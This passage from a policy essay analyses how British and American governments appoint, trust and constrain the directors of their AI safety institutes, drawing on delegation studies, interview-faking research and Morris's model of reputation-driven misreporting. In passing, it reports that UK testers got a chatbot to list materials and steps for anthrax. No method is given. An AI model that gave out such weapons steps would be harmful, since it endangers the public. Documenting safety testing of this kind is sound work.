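Both institutes got closer to the head of government, but only the American one stopped publishing, so closeness doesn't consistently increase or reduce how much an institute says in public. The American institute also lost authority soon after its appointer picked a new director, so a change of director doesn't reliably bring more trust or discretion.

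A comparison of two countries can't isolate the effect of trust. Five other factors (secrecy, money, rivalry, company disputes and changes of leadership) could each be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations, and two countries cover only two of them. The countries also differ in other ways. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government can threaten them directly, while the British government has to persuade them. A British prime minister usually controls Parliament, whereas a US president often faces a hostile Congress.

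Even the visible results are hard to compare. Transformer noted that the published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The British testers may have done more or better work, or the American center may have reported flaws privately.

The biggest problem is measuring trust. If the White House's decision to stop the center's reports is used as evidence that it distrusted the center, the same decision can't also be used to show that distrust reduces authority. A fair test needs an independent sign of trust, such as party membership.

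### Tests with more cases

The finding mentioned earlier, that Congress delegates more when the president's party controls it, comes from David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999). They examined 257 important US laws from 1947 to 1992. They calculated the share of each law's main provisions that gave authority to the executive branch, then reduced it according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as deadlines, spending limits, reporting duties and required consultations.

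Suppose 20 of a law's 40 main provisions delegate authority, so its delegation ratio is 0.50. If the law uses 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint, its discretion score is 0.50 × (1 − 7/14) = 0.25.

The study uses party to measure what people want, which is crude, particularly on AI, where both parties are divided. The sample leaves out bills that Congress never passed because it didn't trust the president to carry them out, so the study could understate the effect of distrust. The score measures the authority that Congress gives to the executive as a whole, not what a president or secretary lets one director do.

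In June 2026, with Republicans controlling Congress and the White House, the House science committee advanced a bill to put the federal AI center at NIST into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The first duties listed in the bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) are broad, such as measuring the risks of AI systems and helping agencies exchange information with outsiders. The bill would also raise the center's authorized funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST.

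After the November elections, Democrats held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Epstein and O'Halloran's pattern holds, a Democratic bill would be more specific about which tests the center must run and what it must report to Congress. Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so Trump would have to accept those details.

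A duty to publish would count as a constraint in Epstein and O'Halloran's score, but it could give the center's director more freedom, because Congress would be limiting what the president may order. If the law had included such a duty, Cairncross could not have stopped the reports with an instruction.

In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan used a law's length to measure how much choice it leaves officials, reasoning that a longer law on the same subject usually leaves less. They compared American states' laws on Medicaid (the health program for people on low incomes) and labor laws in 19 parliamentary democracies. In the states, conflict between the legislature and the governor led to more detailed laws mainly where legislators were well paid and so had the time and skill to write them. In the parliamentary countries, coalition and minority governments tended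 to write longer laws than single-party majority governments.

A law's length is a rough measure, because a long law can grant many powers. But the results suggest that a British government with a secure majority would pass a short law for the institute and leave ministers to fill in the details. Even with legal powers, the director's authority would then still depend heavily on a minister's trust.

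Neither measure would have detected what happened to the US center in 2026, because no law about the center changed. Christine Palus and Susan Webb Yackee's *Clerks or Kings?* (2016) used a method better suited to informal changes, a survey of the heads of American state agencies about the discretion they have. A similar annual survey of the institutes' staff could cover whether they may publish a finding without permission and whom they may warn. At the US center, the answer about publishing would have changed between May and June 2026.

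## Misrepresentation by candidates, directors and governments

Suppose a candidate tells a minister in January that a 20 percent chance of danger would be enough to hold back a model. In June, as director, the same person clears a model that the institute's own staff think has a 25 percent chance of being dangerous. The candidate may have lied in January, but may also have changed their mind since, or may have put the danger at 15 percent, rightly or wrongly. The director may also have objected, but too mildly for anyone to notice.

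Misrepresentation means stating or displaying preferences one does not hold in order to gain or keep a post or the public's trust. It includes lying, but not changing one's mind, making a different estimate or being too tactful.

For outsiders, the timing of a candidate's change of view is probably the best clue to misrepresentation. Candidates who misrepresent their views move toward those of whoever makes the appointment, but an honest change of mind can go either way. Suppose five candidates revised their public views in the year before applying, and all five moved toward the minister's. If each was equally likely to move either way, the chance of all five doing so is 1/32, or about 3 percent. But people often change their minds because of the same events. A minister alarmed by the AI news of autumn 2026 would have found many newly alarmed candidates without any of them lying.

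Tactful wording is harmless as long as the listener understands what it means. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, distinguishes speakers who only change their wording to avoid a bad impression from speakers whose caution causes information to be lost. If every minister knows that a director who says "further testing would be welcome" means "do not release this", the director has hidden nothing. A new minister who takes the phrase literally will be misinformed, even though the director has not lied.

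### Candidates can gain by lying in either direction

If an appointer would hold a model back at a 20 percent chance of danger, candidates do best to claim the same threshold, whether their own is 5 percent or 50 percent. Less cautious candidates therefore overstate their caution when the minister is known to worry about AI, and cautious candidates hide theirs when the minister is skeptical.

The same candidate could have reason to emphasize the risks of AI at one time and innovation at another. Stressing the risks would have helped someone applying to the US center in early 2024. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. After that, the same applicant would have had a better chance by talking about innovation.

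A candidate who thinks the next director could prevent a catastrophe, or that delaying AI causes deaths, has more to gain from a lie than one who mainly wants the salary, so strong convictions don't make a candidate more truthful about them. Giving up shares shows how much a candidate wants the post, but wanting it badly is also a reason to misstate a threshold.

In the earlier screening example, passing the interview raised the appointer's confidence in a candidate from 50 to 60 percent. If unsuitable candidates prepare well enough to pass as often as suitable ones, a pass leaves that confidence at 50 percent. The best ceiling on the director's strictness then stays at 0.64, the level for an unknown candidate. This also hurts suitable candidates, who told the truth but still get the tight limits.

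An appointer can make lying harder by hiding the answer they prefer, but most ministers have made speeches about AI that candidates could use to guess it. It may be easier to have two people with visibly different views separately ask the candidate about the same case. A candidate who gives a security official a threshold of 5 percent and a business minister one of 30 percent has misled at least one of them.

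### How often do applicants fake?

Most of the direct evidence about faking in interviews comes from students. In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, Levashina and Campion (2007) defined faking as consciously distorting answers to get a better score or make a better impression. They wrote a questionnaire and gave it to several groups of American undergraduates who were looking for work. Over 90 percent admitted to some faking, but that includes mild exaggeration and apparently counts anyone who admitted to even a little. Between 28 and 75 percent, depending on the behavior and the group, admitted to faking that was closer to lying, such as inventing an achievement or claiming someone else's.

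For an AI institute, the most relevant kind of faking is pretending to share the interviewer's opinions. In one group, 85 students filled in the questionnaire within a day of a real interview, and 95 percent reported doing this to some extent. Their average score was about 2.5 on a scale where 2 meant "to a little extent" and 3 meant "to a moderate extent".

Some kinds of faking seemed to work. For a student with little interview experience, the estimated chance of a second interview or a job offer was 31 percent with no invention or borrowing and 77 percent with a little. Pretending to agree with the interviewer had no detectable effect, but a minister choosing a director may care much more about a candidate's opinions than a company recruiter does. These estimates are rough because they come from 85 students and the researchers could not account for everything that affects an interview.

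Levashina and Campion also ran an experiment with 151 students in practice interviews. Some students described what they had done, while others said what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Those who answered hypothetical questions faked more, scoring 1.83 against 1.62 on the five-point scale. Follow-up questions raised the score from 1.52 to 1.91, although the researchers had expected them to lower it. Students said afterwards that they could tell from the follow-ups which answers mattered.

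This is a problem for interviewers who want to learn a candidate's threshold by describing a hypothetical AI model and varying the probability of danger. The experiment used follow-ups such as "Why?" and "Could you please elaborate?", so a question that changes the facts of the case may reveal less to the candidate. Still, an interviewer should probably begin with a real decision the candidate made under uncertainty, then check the account with others who were there.

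Personality tests provide evidence from many more people. Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. If scores follow a normal distribution, a gap of 0.45 puts the average applicant above about two-thirds of non-applicants. The pattern differed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants exaggerate the traits they think the job needs.

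Applicants might really be more conscientious than other people, since they completed an application. Testing the same people twice, once as applicants and once with little at stake, avoids that problem. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* combined 20 studies that did this and found that people scored moderately higher as applicants. *Do applicants fake?* estimated that between 30 and 50 percent of applicants raised their scores.

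### Do these findings apply to senior posts?

Senior people seem to adjust their answers too. *Response Distortion and Social Desirability in High-Level Executives*, a master's thesis (Schnure, 2009), compared two groups of executives who had taken a personality test for a consulting firm: 449 candidates for a particular job and 1,223 people taking part in a general review of their company's managers. The groups differed on 8 of the 16 scales, with the candidates coming across as calmer, bolder, more trusting and more open to change. The test also had a scale designed to catch people who present themselves too favorably, but it showed no difference between the groups.

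One of the eight scales measured reasoning, on which it is hard to fake a high score. The candidates did slightly better on it, so they may have tried harder or been a little more able, and some of the other gaps may also have been real. But an appointer shouldn't be reassured when a test's built-in lie scale shows no sign of faking.

Experience may make candidates better at managing interviewers' impressions. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) combined 18 articles covering 8,635 people and found that people already in the labor market used impression management tactics more often than students did, and with more success. These tactics include honest ones, such as drawing attention to a real achievement, so the results don't show that experienced people lie more.

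None of these studies measured anything like a safety preference, so they can't be used to estimate how often would-be directors lie. Levashina and Campion (2006), in *A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview*, proposed that faking depends on capacity, willingness and opportunity. Candidates to run an institute have plenty of capacity, since they are articulate and usually know what the minister thinks. Their willingness probably varies as much as anyone's. They have less opportunity than a student if they have published a lot or worked with the appointer before, as most of the British and American directors had. The student figures are therefore most worrying for candidates who have written little and whom the appointer has never met.

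### Why an honest director might mislead

Once in the job, a director can have a reason to misreport even when they agree with the minister. Morris explained why with a model in which an adviser gets evidence about which of two equally likely situations is true. The evidence is right with a fixed probability above one-half. The adviser reports to a decision-maker, who acts on the report, later learns the truth and then asks the same adviser about a new question.

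The decision-maker isn't sure whether the adviser is a good one, who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, or a biased one, who always wants the decision pushed the same way, whatever the evidence.

Morris did not apply this to AI institutes, but we can do so by letting the two situations be "dangerous" and "safe". The biased adviser is then a zealot who wants every model treated as dangerous. Suppose the tests are right three times in four, a good director reports honestly, and a zealot always warns. Suppose also that the minister initially thinks the director is equally likely to be good or a zealot. Bayes' rule then gives the minister's confidence that the director is good after each report.

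| Director's report | What the minister later learns | Minister's confidence that the director is good |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Nothing | 50% |
| Dangerous | The model was dangerous | 43% |
| Dangerous | The model was safe | 20% |
| Safe | Either | 100% |

A zealot would never call a model safe, and would warn about a dangerous one more reliably than other directors would. A director therefore loses credibility by giving a warning, even a correct one, and gains credibility by saying "safe", even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

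Suppose a good director's tests point to danger. If the director gives an honest warning, the minister chooses a response of 0.58 on the earlier scale from 0 to 1, allowing for the possibility that the director is a zealot. If the director gives a false reassurance, the minister chooses 0.25. With the same squared losses as before, the director expects a loss on this model of 0.22 from honesty and 0.44 from false reassurance. But the warning makes the minister listen less next time, which adds about 0.02 to the expected loss on the next model. Honesty is therefore better unless the next decision matters about 12 times as much as this one.

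A director who must report in spring on a chatbot with a modest flaw, and who expects a far more dangerous model in autumn, could lie about the flaw to save their credibility for the later report. The director's motive would be to get the important decision right, not personal ambition. Morris points out that such lies come when they do the least harm. This is reassuring only if the director has correctly guessed which model is the important one.

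The strategy is also self-defeating if it becomes common. Once the minister expects good directors to say "safe" whatever they find, "safe" carries little information and hardly changes the minister's response. The director then loses less by lying, so lying becomes more tempting. Morris proved that if the later decision is important enough compared with the present one, the first report conveys no information.

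A director suspected of favoring industry might overstate the dangers of a harmless model to look independent, just as a suspected alarmist might understate real ones. Suppose the government hired the director to reassure industry, and the minister fears that this person will call every model safe. Saying "safe" then damages the director's credibility even when it is true, and a warning restores it. People often give extra weight to a reassuring report from someone known to worry about AI, or to a warning from a friend of industry. Such reports are less reliable if the speaker badly wants to lose that reputation.

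A minister may suspect a director of both biases. Morris expected that reports would then cluster in the middle if more than two findings were possible. A series of reports expressing "moderate concern" could mean that every model was moderately worrying, or that the director was afraid of seeming extreme in either direction.

Ministers may still have reason to consider a director's record. In the model, reputation also makes a real zealot tone down some warnings, and it helps the minister identify zealots. These benefits may or may not outweigh the harm from good directors who lie. When the present decision matters more than the later one, good directors tell the truth and the minister gains from tracking their records.

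The model applies only to what the minister can't check. If the adviser can prove afterwards what the evidence was, concern for reputation encourages honesty. A director is therefore more likely to slant a judgment about what a test result means than the result itself, which other testers can check. The British directors' warning to the prime minister that they remained "highly uncertain" may have reflected honest doubt, tact or a wish not to sound like zealots, and it's impossible to tell which from the letter alone.

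### Safety figures without powers

Governments can misrepresent their preferences through the people they appoint. A minister who wants the public to think that AI is under control could appoint a director known for worrying about it, then give the director no authority to act. In the earlier model of advice, a director whose bias is above 0.25 can't usefully advise the minister. A minister who planned to ignore the advice could therefore pick someone extremely strict and get good publicity without changing any decisions. The minister risks the director noticing this and resigning publicly.

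Ian Hogarth's appointment as the first chair of Britain's institute had some features of a symbolic one. He had called for a slowdown in the AI race, but the government gave the institute no power to slow it. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the institute, later told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", yet companies could refuse to show the institute their models.

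But the government had said from the start that the institute would not be a regulator, so it didn't deceive anyone who read the founding paper. It also gave the institute far more money and staff than a purely symbolic body would need. Later ministers defended the same arrangement. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked about giving the institute binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government by describing its commitment to rigorous research into the most serious risks.

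William Ruckelshaus's return to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a clearer example of a trusted person with limited backing. He had been the agency's first head, and President Reagan brought him back in 1983 to restore confidence in it after a scandal. Ruckelshaus was known for his independence because he had left the Justice Department in 1973 after refusing to fire the Watergate prosecutor. Before accepting the EPA job, he negotiated a free hand in choosing his senior staff. Even so, the White House rejected his plan to reduce acid rain, and Reagan said the problem needed more research first. Ruckelshaus's bargain is a useful precedent for a candidate who suspects that a minister wants them only for their reputation.

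### Appointments meant to weaken an agency

Ruckelshaus inherited a scandal that had followed an appointment of the opposite kind. Reagan's first EPA head, Anne Gorsuch, cut the agency's budget and staff sharply and brought far fewer cases against polluters. She said the EPA could do more with less and the states should take over more of the work. She resigned in March 1983, after the House held her in contempt for withholding documents about toxic waste.

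When he was in Congress, Mick Mulvaney called the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a "sick, sad" joke. In November 2017 President Trump made him its acting director. Two months later Mulvaney requested no money for the next quarter from the Federal Reserve, which funds the bureau. He said the bureau's $177 million reserve was enough to cover its costs and that the unspent money would reduce the deficit.

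Neither president hid much about his intentions. Reagan had campaigned against regulation, and Mulvaney's hostility to the bureau was well known. A hostile appointment is misrepresentation only if the government claims to be strengthening an agency while choosing someone to weaken it.

The US government's actions toward its center have matched its words less well. The Commerce Department presented Chris Fall as someone who would help America lead the world in evaluating AI models, but within two months the White House had stopped the center from publishing its assessments. However, Fall was not known as a safety campaigner or an opponent of testing, and the rivalry and secrecy discussed earlier explain the halt in publication at least as well as a plan to weaken the center would.

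When the Associated Press asked about the center in November, the White House did not answer the specific questions. ABC News reported that the White House pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from a council of scientific advisers. OpenAI had by then asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, so industry-wide pressure is not an obvious explanation for the center's treatment.

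An official's claim, made only after Fall resigned, that the appointment had always been temporary is harder to excuse. Either the department left out this important fact when it announced Fall, or the official made up a gentler reason for the departure. Companies negotiating with Fall in June would have wanted to know whether the appointment was temporary.

### Accurate statements that leave a false impression

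The British government's statements about its institute have mostly been accurate but incomplete. In February 2025, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Sims reported in the magazine Security Matters that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "will not change" but spoke in the same sentence of a "renewed focus". The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although its original remit had included harm to society. Kyle was right about the most extreme risks, since the institute was still studying loss of control almost two years later.

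Ministers were similarly careful about access to American models. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In its reply, noted earlier, the Cabinet Office did not address the report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. The institute was more direct. In a letter published that month, it said Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

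In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was tactfully admitting that the access might not last. His wording probably misled few diplomats, but members of the public could easily have missed his meaning.

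### What safeguards cost

Governments can make misrepresentation less rewarding, easier to detect or less harmful. Some safeguards work whoever the director is, so they reduce the need for screening, but others make a bad choice of director harder to undo.

| Safeguard | Main benefit | Main cost | Need for screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Others can check the director's claims | Can help attackers and put companies off | Lower |
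| Shared leadership | One person can't easily distort a finding | Slower decisions, unclear responsibility | Lower, if the leaders differ |
| Selection panel | Harder to install a figurehead or saboteur | Minister may not trust the winner | Shifts to the panel |
| Legislative hearing | Puts the candidate's answers on record | Delay and rehearsed answers | Slightly lower |
| Divestment, recusal, cooling-off periods | Less reason to favor companies | Fewer experts apply | Lower for financial motives only |
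| Fixed term with protection from dismissal | Director can report bad news | Protects a director who deceived | Higher |

A duty to publish turns some of the director's claims into evidence that others can check, and in Morris's model honesty is worthwhile only when such evidence exists. It also stops ministers from quietly suppressing a finding. But some findings are dangerous to publish. The New York Times watched the UK institute's testers get a chatbot to list the materials and steps for making anthrax, and agreed not to name the chatbot. A sensible law would let the institute delay or remove such details and send the full version to a legislative committee. Directors might still avoid tests whose results they would not want to publish, so the law should also require the institute to list what it tested.

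A minister can get some of the same benefit by announcing in advance that a certain test result will lead to a certain restriction. A director then gains less from slanting the interpretation of that result. The drawback is inflexibility, since a result that seemed alarming when the minister wrote the rule may be trivial a year later.

When several people lead an institute, one leader's distortion gets through only if others go along with it. Before the changes of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had a chair, a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and a research director alongside its director. Its advisory board included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and people from national security. If each of two leaders independently had an 18 percent chance of being badly biased, the chance that both were would be only about 3 percent. But leaders chosen by the same minister, or drawn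 from the same few companies, are likely to share biases. Three of the institute's senior figures had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

A selection panel makes it harder for a minister to install a figurehead or a saboteur, but it gives candidates a reason to tell the panel what it wants to hear. A director whom the minister didn't choose may also get less discretion. Moving testing outside government would also keep ministers out. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. This could replace bias from ministers with bias from companies, which would have more influence over who tests their models.

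Hearings give legislators public answers to compare with the director's later conduct. But candidates rehearse for them, and in Britain the committee's opinion usually doesn't bind the minister. In 2016 a House of Commons committee rejected Amanda Spielman as chief inspector of schools, and the education secretary appointed her anyway.

Legislators can also question directors after the appointment, but only if the directors attend. In September 2026 Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when members would be away at party conferences. De Zoete had only taken over in August, so a muddled handover is a likelier explanation than evasion. Still, the committee needed the institute's evidence to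 finish an inquiry into AI and work, and could do little more than complain in writing.

Rules on divestment, recusal and later employment remove some reasons to be lenient, but they also shrink the pool of candidates. If candidates' ability is random, the best of 20 will on average be at about the 95th percentile, and the best of 5 at about the 83rd. A rule that drives away three-quarters of the candidates would therefore tend to produce a less able director. This is a particular risk in a field where most experts own shares in AI companies or hope to work for one. The government could keep more candidates by paying people for a waiting period. None of these rules affects a director who is too strict or too lenient out of conviction.

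A fixed term with protection from dismissal lets a director deliver bad news without fear of being fired. A fixed term alone is not enough. President Trump fired James Comey as head of the FBI in 2017, less than four years into a ten-year term. But protection from dismissal also makes it harder to remove a director who lied to get the job.

The earlier figures give an idea of the appointer's loss. Suppose a director who passed the record check has an 82 percent chance of a bias of 0.1 and an 18 percent chance of a bias of 0.5. With the best ceiling, 0.77, the expected loss per model is 0.011 if the bias is 0.1 and 0.113 if it is 0.5. Over five years with one model a year, the expected total is about 0.15 if the appointer can't remove the director. It falls to about 0.09 if the appointer discovers a bad choice after a year and can hire a replacement from a similar pool of candidates.

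It is optimistic to assume that an appointer would discover the misrepresentation that quickly, because a director's needless delays can look like prudence. The harder it is to detect a bad director, the less an appointer gives up by losing the power to dismiss one. A law could also allow dismissal for proven deception and require the reasons to be published, though it would be hard to prove what a candidate believed at the interview.

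American law may rule out strong protection from dismissal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. The US center only gives advice, so there is a weaker case that its director exercises the president's power. But if Congress gave the center authority to delay a release, the director's protection would be easier to challenge in court.
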